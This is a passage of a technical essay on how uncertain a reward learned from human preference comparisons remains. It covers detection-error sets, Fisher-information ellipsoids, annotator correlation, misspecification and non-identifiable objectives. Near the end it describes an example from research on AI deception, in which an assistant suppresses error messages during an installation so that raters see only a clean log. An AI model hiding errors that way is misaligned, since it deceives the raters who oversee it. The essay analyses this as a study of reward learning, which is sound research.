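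### From a radius to an ellipsoid

So far the candidates have differed in one number, the sum of the two weights. Now let the reward be a weighted sum of any number of features, and let xᵢ be the list of differences in features between the two answers in query i. If v is the candidate's weights minus the baseline's, then dᵢ is the weighted sum v·xᵢ, and

D² = vᵀMv, where M = the sum over queries of Iᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

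The matrix M is the Fisher information, which measures how much the answers reveal about the weights in each direction. The candidate set at a 10% error is every set of weights with

vᵀMv ≤ 2.56² ≈ 6.6.

This is an ellipse for two features and an ellipsoid for more, narrow in directions that the queries test well and wide in directions that they test badly. D² is also the sum of the relative entropies between the baseline and the candidate in both directions. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out this link between Fisher information and distance. In the economists' units, the 10% rule is therefore a relative-entropy budget of about 3.3, close to the 3.08 that Balter and Pelsser obtain from their 80% power rule.

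In the original version of the assistant example, all the queries point the same way, and the ellipse stretches into an endless strip. Suppose instead that the developer asks 200 of the original queries and 35 in which the better answer is one unit higher on correctness alone. The gap in the new pairs is ½ under the baseline, so I is 0.235. The distance becomes

D² = 39.3 × (change in a + b)² + 8.2 × (change in a)².

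At a 10% error, a + b can differ from its baseline value of 1 by up to 0.41, and a can differ from its baseline value of ½ by up to 0.89, but they can't both reach these limits at once. An objective that counts only correctness and one that counts only persuasiveness each have a detection error of about 24%, so both stay in the set. The candidate with a = 2 and b = −1 drops out because its error is 1.6% by the formula and about 3% by an exact count. The two figures differ because the disagreement is no longer small.

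The evidence now determines the maximin choice. Zhu and colleagues show that an answer's worst-case reward over an ellipsoid is its reward under the baseline minus the radius times the length of its feature list, as measured by the inverse of the information matrix. For the set above, the worst case is 0.59 for the sound answer and −3.26 for the slick answer, while declining is worth 0, so the assistant gives the sound answer.

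Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid has almost the same shape, but they count every query's feature differences equally and put a worst-case value for I into the radius. M gives each query its own I, so an easy pair counts for less than a close one.

The developer can partly control the shape of the ellipsoid by choosing the queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this choice as an experimental design problem, in which each query adds a term to the Fisher information matrix. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that one classical approach, D-optimal design, maximises the determinant of that matrix, which shrinks the ellipsoid's volume. In the assistant example, splitting the 235 queries evenly between the two kinds of pair would cut the ellipse's area by 29%. It would narrow the range for a from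 0.89 to 0.49 on either side, but widen the range for a + b from 0.41 to 0.53. The survey warns that such designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model. The same caution applies to the ellipsoid, because each I depends on the baseline's prediction.

### Three sets that look alike

An ellipsoid around a fitted objective could easily pass for a confidence set or a Bayesian credible set. The three answer different questions.

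The indistinguishable set contains the objectives that a test on these queries could not reliably distinguish from the baseline. A developer can compute it before any queries are answered, since it depends only on the baseline and the list of queries. A confidence set is computed from the observed answers, using a procedure that captures the true weights in, say, 95% of repeated samples. A credible set combines the answers with a prior and contains the true weights with 95% probability given both.

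The difference is clearest when the answers are surprising. Suppose the developer fixed the baseline at a + b = 1 using earlier data, then asks 235 of the original queries, and people pick the better answer in 188 of them, or 80%. A 95% confidence interval from the new answers runs from about 1.07 to 1.71, while the indistinguishable set still runs from 0.62 to 1.38. The new answers are about 20 times as likely at the set's upper end as at the baseline, and about 16,000 times as likely at the baseline as at the set's lower end. A developer who has these answers but still plans for the whole set is including objectives near the lower end that the data have already ruled out.

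Once the developer refits the baseline to the same answers, all three sets have the same centre, and with enough data they also have the same shape. For the linear model, *Reviving The Classics* notes that the best fit is approximately normally distributed around the true weights, with the inverse of M as its covariance matrix, so an ordinary confidence set is an ellipsoid built from M. A credible set has the same form once the data outweigh the prior. In the assistant example, if people pick the better answer in 7 out of 10 queries, a normal prior on a + b with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 pulls the estimate from 0.85 to 0.31. If they pick it in 172 out of 235, the same prior moves the estimate only from 1.00 to 0.93.

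The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which underlies this agreement, usually assumes that earlier answers don't influence which pairs come next. Active learning breaks that assumption because it uses past answers to choose each pair. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for Bradley–Terry data collected this way, provided that the algorithm sometimes picks a pair at random. Credible and confidence sets can therefore still agree when the queries are adaptive. The detection-error formula assumes a fixed list of pairs and would need a similar argument to cover adaptive queries.

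The sets can differ greatly in size even when they share a centre and shape. The table compares a 95% confidence set with the 10% indistinguishable set, whose radius is always D = 2.56. The comparison assumes that the baseline is the best fit to the same queries and that there are many more queries than features.

| Number of features | Radius of 95% confidence set (D) | Detection error at that radius | Chance that the 10% set contains the true weights |
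|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 11% | 96% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 100 | 11.15 | about 1 in 80 million | practically 0 |

For the assistant, with two features, the confidence set and the detection-error set nearly coincide, and a developer could use either. With 100 features, the confidence set is much larger. Its radius grows with the number of features, as in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, because the fit can be slightly wrong in every direction at once and the errors add up. The detection-error radius stays at 2.56 because the test concerns one known difference, regardless of how many other directions there are. Balter and Pelsser's threshold likewise stays at 2.48 when they move from one source of uncertainty to several.

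This matters for reward models because they have many features. With 100 features, the true weights are typically about D = 10 from the best fit. The two could be told apart using a fresh batch of the same queries, with an error probability of about three in ten million. The 10% rule would then reject the true objective as too easy to distinguish from the baseline, even though the baseline is wrong.

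Balter and Pelsser would object to judging their forward-looking set by its coverage. They regard a confidence interval as too narrow, because it admits only models of the baseline's own form with different parameters. A similar point holds for preferences. The definition of D uses only the gaps dᵢ, so an objective with no weights or features, such as a differently built neural network, can belong to the indistinguishable set. The set therefore admits more kinds of objective than the confidence ellipsoid does, but this doesn't correct the radius, since the true objective's distance from a fit with 100 features is the same under either definition.

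### When there are thousands of candidates

The table shows a selection problem. A fitting procedure effectively compares a huge number of objectives and returns the one that best fits the answers, including their noise. Even if each pairwise test has a low error rate, some false objective can still fit the answers better than the true one.

Suppose the candidates are the true objective and 1,000 false ones. If each false objective has a 10% chance of beating the true one, the developer should expect about 100 of them to do so. Reducing each one's chance to at most 1 in 10,000 is enough to keep the chance that any of them wins below 10%. This requires D = 7.4 instead of 2.56, which takes about 8 times as many queries, or about 16 times as many for a million candidates. The number of queries rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the increase is too large to ignore.

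A similar rule holds for objectives with continuous weights, which can't be listed one by one. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the covering number, the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the class is within a chosen tolerance of one of them. In this analysis, the data needed for a near-optimal policy grows with the logarithm of the covering number. It also depends on a coverage coefficient, which compares how much two rewards can differ on any one answer with how much they differ on average over the data. For linear rewards, this coefficient has the same form as the feature length in Zhu and colleagues' worst case, so an answer unlike those in the data makes both larger.

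Not knowing which difference to look for also adds more queries when there are many features. With 100 features, a statistician who knows the direction of the difference reaches a 10% error at D = 2.56. One who must watch all 100 directions needs a D of about 6.5, which takes more than six times as many queries. When each hypothesis is a set, Fauß and colleagues describe the standard method as finding the two members, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart, and building the test for them. They also explain that this method doesn't simply extend to three or more hypotheses because a single hardest combination may not exist.

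A pairwise test also assumes that one of its two objectives is right. It still picks a winner if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula under any reward. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) test the formula itself. When k people compare every pair among m items, the smallest overall departure that their test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mk). Real data can fail this kind of check. Xing found cycles in human votes on pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena, meaning that the strengths of preference around a loop of models don't cancel out. These cycles were larger than sampling noise would explain. No single reward can produce them, so any baseline fitted to such votes is an approximation at best.

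A developer can address much of this by checking the formula first and using a threshold that grows with the number of features. The drawback is that the resulting set looks more like a confidence set than the economists' original. The same arithmetic applies to any difference between objectives that the queries reveal.

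## How does the size depend on the number of queries?

An economist's sample is limited to historical data. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, apply detection errors to a small model of monetary policy with 147 observations. A test on that sample confuses one of their worst-case models with the baseline 25% of the time, and they conclude that a central bank could reasonably guard against models of that kind. An AI developer can pay for more answers, so the developer's budget partly determines how cautious the system will be.

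At a 10% detection error, the 5.8/√n rule gives these sets for the original assistant queries, in which the better answer is one unit higher on both qualities.

| Queries | Radius | Range of a + b | How often people would pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 1.58 | 60% to 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 72.0% to 74.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0058 | 0.994 to 1.006 | 73.0% to 73.2% |

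The sound answer's reward is a + b, so the lower end of each range is also the worst-case reward. With fewer than about 33 queries, the worst case falls below zero and a maximin assistant declines to answer. The effect is in the right direction, since more evidence should reduce caution. But a developer who uses the last row treats a rate of 73.3% as practically ruled out, which makes sense only if the million answers are independent and the Bradley–Terry formula is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point.

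### Which queries count?

The simplest choice for n is the number of labels collected, where a label is one recorded answer to a query. This matches the economists' practice, and anyone with the data can check it. A developer who stops at 100 labels gets a wide set, which makes the system cautious. That caution is justified even if the developer stopped only to save money, because the uncertainty is the same whatever the reason for stopping. With 100 labels, the fitted value of a + b has a standard error of 0.23.

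Another option is to count the labels that the developer could afford. Lasting doubt seems reasonable in economics because nobody can resolve it, but less reasonable when a week's spending would remove it. If the developer has 100 labels and could afford 10,000, the affordable count gives a radius of 0.058. A set that narrow around a fit to 100 labels contains the true value only about 20% of the time, because labels that nobody has bought can't correct the fit. The affordable count helps a developer decide whether to buy more labels before training, but it is a poor guide to how cautious to be without them.

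Balter and Pelsser's forward-looking test suggests counting the labels expected in future. They interpret the length of the test horizon as the amount of additional information a decision-maker would consider. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels a month on a deployed assistant and retrains it every month. Errors much larger than 0.058 would probably show up in a month's labels, while smaller ones would often remain after retraining. Counting future labels is a sensible way to choose which errors to guard against if the month's mistakes are easy to undo. If a mistake is irreversible, labels that arrive afterwards are no help. For such actions, the right count is the number of labels collected before the system acts, which the developer can increase by waiting.

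The discounting argument of Anderson and colleagues rules out waiting when, as in the consumption example, lowering the detection error from 10% to 1% takes another 135 years. A developer with 10,000 labels would need about 23,000 more for the same improvement, and a hundred annotators answering 50 queries a day could supply them within a week. At the discount factor in the consumption example, a week's delay reduces the benefit by about 0.04%, so discounting gives the developer almost no reason to accept the higher error.

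The argument regains some force when a developer has many separate questions to settle. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies how many judgments it takes to tell which of two models people prefer. If people prefer one model with probability ½ + δ, a standard test needs about 2.63/δ² judgments to detect this 90% of the time. Detecting a preference of 56% to 44% therefore takes about 730 judgments, while a typical pair on Chatbot Arena has at most 500. One such question is cheap to settle, but a thousand would take about 730,000 judgments. The limit is then the price of labels, which a developer has to weigh against the value of a smaller set.

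### Why ten thousand labels can be worth 385

The radius formula also assumes that all answers are independent. Answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, because some people are stricter, more careful or more easily impressed than others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction, in the context of test prompts written from shared templates. Applied to annotators, it is

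effective number of labels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same annotator.

Suppose 20 annotators give 500 labels each, with a correlation of 0.05. In the assistant example, this means that annotators' individual rates of picking the better answer vary around 73% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 385 independent ones, and the radius is 0.29 instead of 0.058.

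| Labels | Annotators | Effective number | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 385 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 400 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,900 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,300 | 0.063 |

Buying another 990,000 labels from the same 20 annotators barely changes the radius, because the effective number of labels can't exceed the number of annotators divided by ρ, which is 400 here. A developer who wants a smaller set would do far better to hire more annotators.

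The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, a developer needs to know who gave each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets don't reliably include this. Ratings from automated judges can be far more correlated than ratings from people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when a language model rates the same item ten times, which makes the ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

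*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that this correction, which puts the effective number into a likelihood, is a rough shortcut, and that a model in which each cluster has its own rate is more principled. Both methods average over annotators, which makes sense only if it is reasonable to pool people who may have different objectives.

### The standard bound

Theoretical work on how such sets shrink often starts from a bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for the linear model. With k features and n queries, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

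distance from the fit to the true weights ≤ C × √[ (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

The distance gives more weight to differences that the queries test strongly. C is a constant, B is the maximum length allowed for the weight vector, and λ is a small number that the analyst chooses.

Apart from the λ term, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, as the detection-error radius does. At δ = 5%, keeping the bound the same with 100 features instead of 2 takes about 20 times as many queries.

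The number γ is the worst-case value of the information I, taken at the largest reward the model allows. Raising that reward from 1 to 3 makes the bound 4.3 times as wide, which takes about 19 times as many queries to offset. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this part of the bound with its square root, so about 4 times as many queries are enough.

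The λ term covers directions that no query tests. With the value of λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest, the set's width in an untested direction is a fixed multiple of B, however large n is, so their guarantee for the maximin policy multiplies the bound by a measure of how well the queries cover the best answers. They prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the √(k/n) rate by more than a constant factor. Since they leave C unspecified, the bound shows how a radius should change with n, but we can't use it to calculate the radius for 10,000 queries.

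### Choosing queries that shrink the set

Coverage affects the guarantee separately from n, so choosing better queries can help more than adding queries of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features is covered worst by past queries. In the assistant example, after 200 of the original queries and 35 in which the answers differ only in correctness, a natural next query compares an answer that is one unit more correct with one that is one unit more persuasive. The variance of the estimated gap is about 20 times as large for this pair as for an original pair.

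If the developer had used such pairs for the 35 extra queries, the weight on correctness could differ from its baseline value by up to 0.48 instead of 0.89, while the range for a + b would stay the same. Reaching 0.48 with correctness-only pairs would take more than a hundred of them.

Several methods use this idea. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use experimental design to pick informative comparisons, and collect them in batches so that several people can answer at once. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a design whose near-optimal guarantee adapts to the particular problem instead of covering only the worst case.

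*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to find the best policy without learning the whole reward. It trains several reward models and uses them to produce several estimates of how valuable each course of action is. Each query then compares two courses of action, chosen because the estimates disagree most about their difference in value. This is meant to shrink the set's diameter, the largest disagreement between any two candidates about any two policies. The paper reports strong results with as few as ten queries on simulated robot-arm tasks. By the 5.8/√n rule, ten of the assistant's original queries would leave a radius of 1.8, which is too wide to be useful, so the number of queries means little unless we also know what the queries were.

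In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection usually did well with simulated answers, but with crowd-sourced human labels it didn't beat random selection for any method, perhaps because the labels mixed people with different preferences. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are similarly informative, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. Selection helps when a few types provide most of the information, which was uncommon in Lee's data. But Lee's result concerns which of two models people prefer overall, and a developer who wants to separate correctness from persuasiveness is more likely to have a few especially informative pairs.

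People may also find those pairs especially hard to judge. Xing gives a lower bound on errors that holds even when each query depends on all earlier answers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible objectives and no query provides more than 0.01 units of relative entropy between any two. Identifying the right objective with at most a 10% chance of error then takes at least 550 labels. If people are half as attentive, the minimum rises to about 2,200. Choosing queries cleverly can't get around this minimum unless it also makes people more attentive.

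### When the data decide what to ask and when to stop

Adaptive selection doesn't change the formula for the likelihood ratio. The next query depends only on past answers, so the probability of choosing it is the same under both candidates and cancels out. But the total information D² varies with the answers, while the formula for the error probability, Φ(−D/2), treats it as fixed. Developers can estimate that probability by simulation, as economists do for complicated models, provided they simulate the selection rule too.

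Stopping rules can make false rejections more likely. Suppose a developer runs an ordinary 5% test on a candidate after each batch of queries and discards the candidate the first time the test rejects it. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of discarding a true candidate is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single check.

A stricter threshold prevents this. If the candidate is true, the likelihood ratio of the baseline to the candidate averages 1 at every stage, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds for any method of choosing queries from past answers and any stopping rule, as long as the developer fixed the baseline in advance.

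Schlaginhaufen and colleagues provide a set with the same kind of protection, meaning that with high probability it contains the true weights at all times. Its squared radius has a term of k log(n/k) in place of Zhu and colleagues' k. Ignoring constants, this makes the set about twice as wide at 10,000 queries, whether there are 2 features or 100.

A planned stopping rule can also save queries. In the assistant example, a test between the baseline and a candidate whose weights add up to ½ needs about 120 queries for a 10% error. Abraham Wald's sequential test stops once the answers are about nine times as probable under one as under the other, and it reaches the same error after about 70 queries on average.

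### Precise estimates of the wrong objective

All these calculations assume that the model of human choice is right. Spanos (2023) notes that, in general, large samples help only if the statistical model's assumptions are valid. A simple case where the model is wrong shows why this matters for the radius.

Suppose people click at random in 10% of queries, and the analyst ignores it. For a pair with a true gap of 3, a careful person picks the better answer 95.3% of the time. With random clicks, the rate is

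0.9 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.7%.

Under Bradley–Terry, 90.7% corresponds to a gap of 2.28. As the number of queries grows, the estimate approaches this value and the set shrinks around it. After about 200 queries, the 10% set no longer includes the true gap. At 10,000 queries, the set's radius is 0.09, and the true gap is about eight times that distance from the baseline.

Smaller samples tolerate more error of this kind. With a gap of 1, as in the original assistant queries, and 100 queries, clicks must be random in about 50% of queries before the set excludes the true objective. The threshold falls to about 5% at 10,000 queries and 0.5% at a million.

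Underestimating a gap needn't lead to bad decisions, since the better answer still ranks higher. But Xing constructs a case in which the ranking is also wrong. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People pay much more attention when they compare B with C than when they compare A with either, so their log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. In every pair, most people choose the better answer. But if the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because people choose B over C so consistently.

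With unlimited data, the fitted reward of B is about 0.12 higher than that of A. According to the ellipsoid formula, the 10% set includes some objectives that correctly rank A above B until there are about 3,800 comparisons. After that, every objective in the set ranks B first. A maximin system that used fewer comparisons would at least have accounted for the possibility that A was better.

Averaging over more annotators removes independent errors centred on the right answer, but not a persistent error that the annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such an error by shifting many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and note that there is less public evidence about strain in preference ranking than in content moderation.

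### Remedies and their costs

A developer who suspects random clicking can put it in the model. If ℓ is the share of random clicks,

P(a person picks the better answer) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) × the Bradley–Terry probability.

If ℓ is known to be 10%, the estimate for the pair above returns to 3. Each query then provides 44% as much information about the gap as a query to a careful person would, so the radius at 10,000 queries is 0.18. The set is twice as wide as the one from the wrong model, but it is centred correctly.

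Usually ℓ is unknown, and the developer can't estimate it from answers about one pair. A rate of 90.7% fits a gap of 2.28 with no random clicks, a gap of 3 with 10%, or an enormous gap with just over 18%. The developer can add check questions with obvious answers, which people get wrong only when they click at random. With 400 of these, the standard error of the estimate of ℓ is about 2 percentage points. Lowering or raising ℓ by that much changes the estimated gap from 3 to about 2.8 or 3.3, and more queries about the original pair don't narrow this range. People may also be more careful on obvious questions than on hard ones.

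*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows for deliberately reversed labels as well as careless ones. Its method assumes an upper limit on the number of reversals, which the developer has to supply. It gives less weight to comparisons in poorly tested directions and widens the confidence set to allow for that many reversals. The penalty on total performance grows in proportion to the number of reversals. Random clicking in 10% of queries reverses about 5% of labels, so reversals grow in proportion to queries and the penalty per query stays the same as data accumulate.

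A more general remedy is to stop assuming the logistic formula. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the chance of preferring an answer rises with its advantage in reward, and estimates the shape of the curve from the data. This covers random clicking at a constant rate, but not Xing's example, in which the chance also depends on which pair people see.

The drawback is that preferences no longer fix the scale of the reward. In the original assistant queries, every gap is the same, so any positive value of a + b fits a 73% rate equally well with a suitable curve. The set therefore has no upper limit, and the radius of 0.058 at 10,000 queries no longer applies. For this reason, Kallus aims to learn a good policy rather than recover the reward. This requires enough variety in the answers and the assumption that rewards which fit the preferences equally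 well lead to the same policy. Two of Kallus's three methods have convergence rates. The third is proven to find the right policy eventually, but without a rate, so a developer can't tell from the proof how much closer another 10,000 labels would get them.

Extra measurements, such as response time, could help separate small gaps from inattention. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times revealed something, because people were slower on close comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) finds a much weaker signal in real preference annotation, where the correlation between an annotator's response time and how strongly annotators agreed was only −0.08, and it arose largely because longer texts take longer to read.

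A cruder option is to set a minimum radius that applies however many labels the developer collects. A developer who thinks that up to 10% of clicks may be random would need a minimum of about 0.72 for a pair with a gap of 3. This number comes from a judgment about how wrong the model of human choice might be, and can't be derived from detection errors.

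## What happens when no amount of preference data can tell two objectives apart?

A minimum radius protects against a wrong model of how people choose. But suppose people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, their answers are independent, and the developer can collect any number of them. The weights a = 2 and b = −1 still fit the assistant's original queries exactly as well as the baseline does.

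### The detection error stays at 50%

Take any rule that reads the record of answers and picks one of two candidates. If the candidates are observationally equivalent, every possible record has the same probability under both. The rule therefore picks the baseline with the same probability, t, whichever candidate is true. It is wrong with probability 1 − t when the baseline is true, and with probability t when the other candidate is true. Hence

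average error = ½ × (1 − t) + ½ × t = ½.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of queries or the quality of the test. The definition that Hansen and colleagues use gives the same figure in a slightly odd way. The log likelihood ratio is zero for every record, and they count a tie as a mistake only when the baseline is true. The error rate is therefore 100% when the baseline is true and 0% when the alternative is true, for an average of 50%.

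Conversely, a detection error of exactly 50% implies observational equivalence. This error is half the baseline average of min(R, 1), where R is the likelihood ratio, so it reaches 50% only if R never falls below 1. Since R averages at most 1 under the baseline, it must then equal 1 for every record.

Under the economists' rule, any threshold below 50% therefore keeps all the baseline's equivalents in the set at every sample size. With more queries of the same kind, the error for every other candidate falls towards zero, and the set shrinks to the identified set, which contains every objective that would remain possible after unlimited data of that kind. In the assistant example, with weights (a, b), the identified set is the line a + b = 1, which includes (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1) and even (1001, −1000).

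### Maximin along the line

A choice among four options shows how this affects the assistant's decision. The assistant can give a correct but dull answer, which scores 1 for correctness and 0 for persuasiveness, or a persuasive but wrong answer, which scores 0 for correctness and 1 for persuasiveness. It can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two, or refuse, which has a reward of zero. The table shows each option's worst reward over the 10% set, with no limit on the size of the weights.

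| Option | Reward | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dull | a | no lower limit | no lower limit | no lower limit |
| Persuasive but wrong | b | no lower limit | no lower limit | no lower limit |
| Even mixture | (a + b)/2 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.497 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture is worth exactly 0.5 under every pair of weights on the line. The small shortfalls in the table come from the remaining uncertainty about a + b. A maximin assistant therefore chooses the mixture and gives a wrong answer half the time. If the mixture isn't available, it refuses, whether after a hundred queries or a million.

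The mixture wins because its average scores, ½ and ½, are in the same proportion as the score differences in the queried pairs, so the query answers determine its value. If the weights are unlimited, the value of any option with scores in a different proportion has no lower bound. The mixture also works only if the assistant follows the coin flip without reconsidering. If the coin selects the persuasive answer and the assistant applies maximin again before speaking, it will refuse.

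Giving a refusal a reward of zero is an assumption. Comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant, so an absolute standard requires choosing an origin, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. Suppose every answer, but not a refusal, carries an extra reward c, which is negative if people would rather hear nothing on the subject. Comparisons between answers never reveal c. The mixture is now worth 0.5 + c, so if the set includes c = −1, the assistant refuses even when the mixture is available. The developer can learn c by having people compare refusals with answers.

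### Why harm leaves a trace in economics

In the standard case in economics, the decision-maker knows the payoffs and observes everything that affects them. An adversary can't change the losses without changing the records, as with Cateau's central bank.

We can put a number on this link. Suppose the payoff depends only on the observations that the test uses, and its best and worst possible values differ by M. Replacing the baseline with an alternative then changes the average payoff by at most

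M × (1 − 2 × detection error).

The expression in brackets is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event, and the average payoff can't change by more than that fraction of its range. If M is 100, an alternative with a 10% error can lower the average payoff by up to 80, one with a 40% error by up to 20, and one with a 49% error by up to 2. At 50% the loss is zero, so a model that no test could distinguish from the baseline is harmless. Hansen and colleagues have a similar bound for their own model, in which the value of a plan falls below a cautious benchmark by at most θ times the squared shift in the shocks. The same squared shift builds up evidence against the baseline.

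Preference data can fail to distinguish two objectives even when relying on the wrong one could cause a large loss. An objective affects the probability of a preference record only through the reward gaps between the answers in each queried pair. Suppose two candidate objectives differ only in that one gives 1,000 less reward to an answer outside those pairs. Every record has the same probability under both, but a system that relies on the wrong candidate can lose 1,000.

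Economists run into this problem when the payoffs are unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces one version to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar on inferring payoffs from people's choices over time. A family of reward functions produces exactly the same behaviour, so no estimator that uses only the behaviour can distinguish them.

Another case comes from a model by Hansen and colleagues, in which a consumer with more doubts and less patience can consume and invest exactly as a more trusting, more patient consumer does. Data on consumption and investment therefore can't separate doubt from patience. But the two consumers would price risky assets differently, so economists can look at asset prices instead.

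In the robustness literature, the closest case to an untested objective is a hidden state. Hansen and colleagues study a version of their model where the consumer sees only total income. There the adversary can also do harm by widening the gap between the consumer's estimate of the parts of income and their true values, which they call deception. This distortion still shows up eventually in what the consumer observes, because the hidden part matters to the consumer only by helping to predict later income. In their calculations, it affects the price of risk only for returns over several periods. The bound above would fail if a hidden state affected payoffs directly and never influenced anything that people observe, as with a reward for an answer to a question nobody asks.

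### Where equivalent objectives come from

In the assistant example, the equivalence comes from a narrow choice of queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general rule that comparisons identify only the parameter directions that affect differences in reward. Some objectives can remain equivalent even when people compare every possible pair.

Skalse and colleagues work out how much remains for systems that act over many steps. Suppose people compare complete courses of action, from start to finish, and choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Unlimited answers then leave two kinds of freedom. Rewards for steps that can never occur can take any value. The other freedom is potential shaping, in which we give every situation a number Φ and add

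γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting situation). If Φ is the same for every possible start, each total changes by the same amount, so neither people's choices nor the best behaviour changes. When people can also compare fragments of any length, potential shaping drops out and only the impossible steps remain free.

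These results depend on people making mistakes in a particular pattern, because the choices of someone who never made any would reveal only which option is better, not by how much. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so these rankings can't tell the two objectives apart.

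With Bradley–Terry noise, the two objectives are no longer equivalent, but the choices they predict differ very little. People would choose the safe result over the win about 12 times in 100,000 if the win is worth 9, and about twice in 100,000 if it is worth 11. Distinguishing the two with a 10% error takes about 31,000 queries. Objectives that are separable in theory can therefore be indistinguishable with any realistic number of queries. The economists' rule still works as intended here, since it eventually drops the wrong candidate.

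Knox and colleagues mainly challenge the assumption, made by most methods, that a person who compares two segments of behaviour looks only at the total reward within each segment. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to each step raises the total of every two-step segment by 4, so no comparison between such segments changes. But the robot now gains a point for every step and does best by never reaching the goal. A detection test on these comparisons has a 50% error, although the robot should finish under one objective and avoid finishing under the other.

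A related gap appears when each segment is a single step, as in the best-known applications to language models. The comparisons then contain no information about how much weight to put on later steps. Two developers with the same fitted reward could choose different weights and train systems that behave differently, and both choices would fit the comparisons equally well.

Equivalence can also arise because raters see only part of what happened. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore depend on an average over the events that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

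Suppose the rater thinks there is an 80% chance of an ordinary success and a 20% chance of a success with errors suppressed. If these are really worth 5 and 1, the average is 4.2. An objective that values them at 0 and 21 has the same average and predicts the same choices, but it rewards the assistant for hiding errors. The paper proves more generally that, even when the developer knows exactly what raters believe, an objective fits all their feedback if it differs from the true one only by a constant and by changes that average to zero under those beliefs.

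The learning system can lack information too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that a reward model that scores each observation without memory can't distinguish cases that differ only in a hidden state. It proposes estimating the hidden state from the history, which helps only if the estimates are accurate enough. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think we should expect some ambiguity in rewards inferred from behaviour to be irreducible, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

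### When the ambiguity is harmless

Many of these equivalent objectives would lead to the same decision, and then the ambiguity does no damage. Skalse and colleagues state this as a formal test. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data would reveal if R were the true reward, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

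f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the assistant example, f reveals only a + b. The test is satisfied if the assistant must choose between refusing and giving the sound answer, because the sound answer is worth 1 at every point on the line. It fails if the choice is between the dull answer and the persuasive one, because the dull answer is better under (1, 0) and the persuasive one is better under (0, 1). For any reward that is a weighted sum of features, the ambiguity is harmless if the difference in features between any two available options is a linear combination of the differences in the queried pairs. A developer can check this sufficient condition before training.

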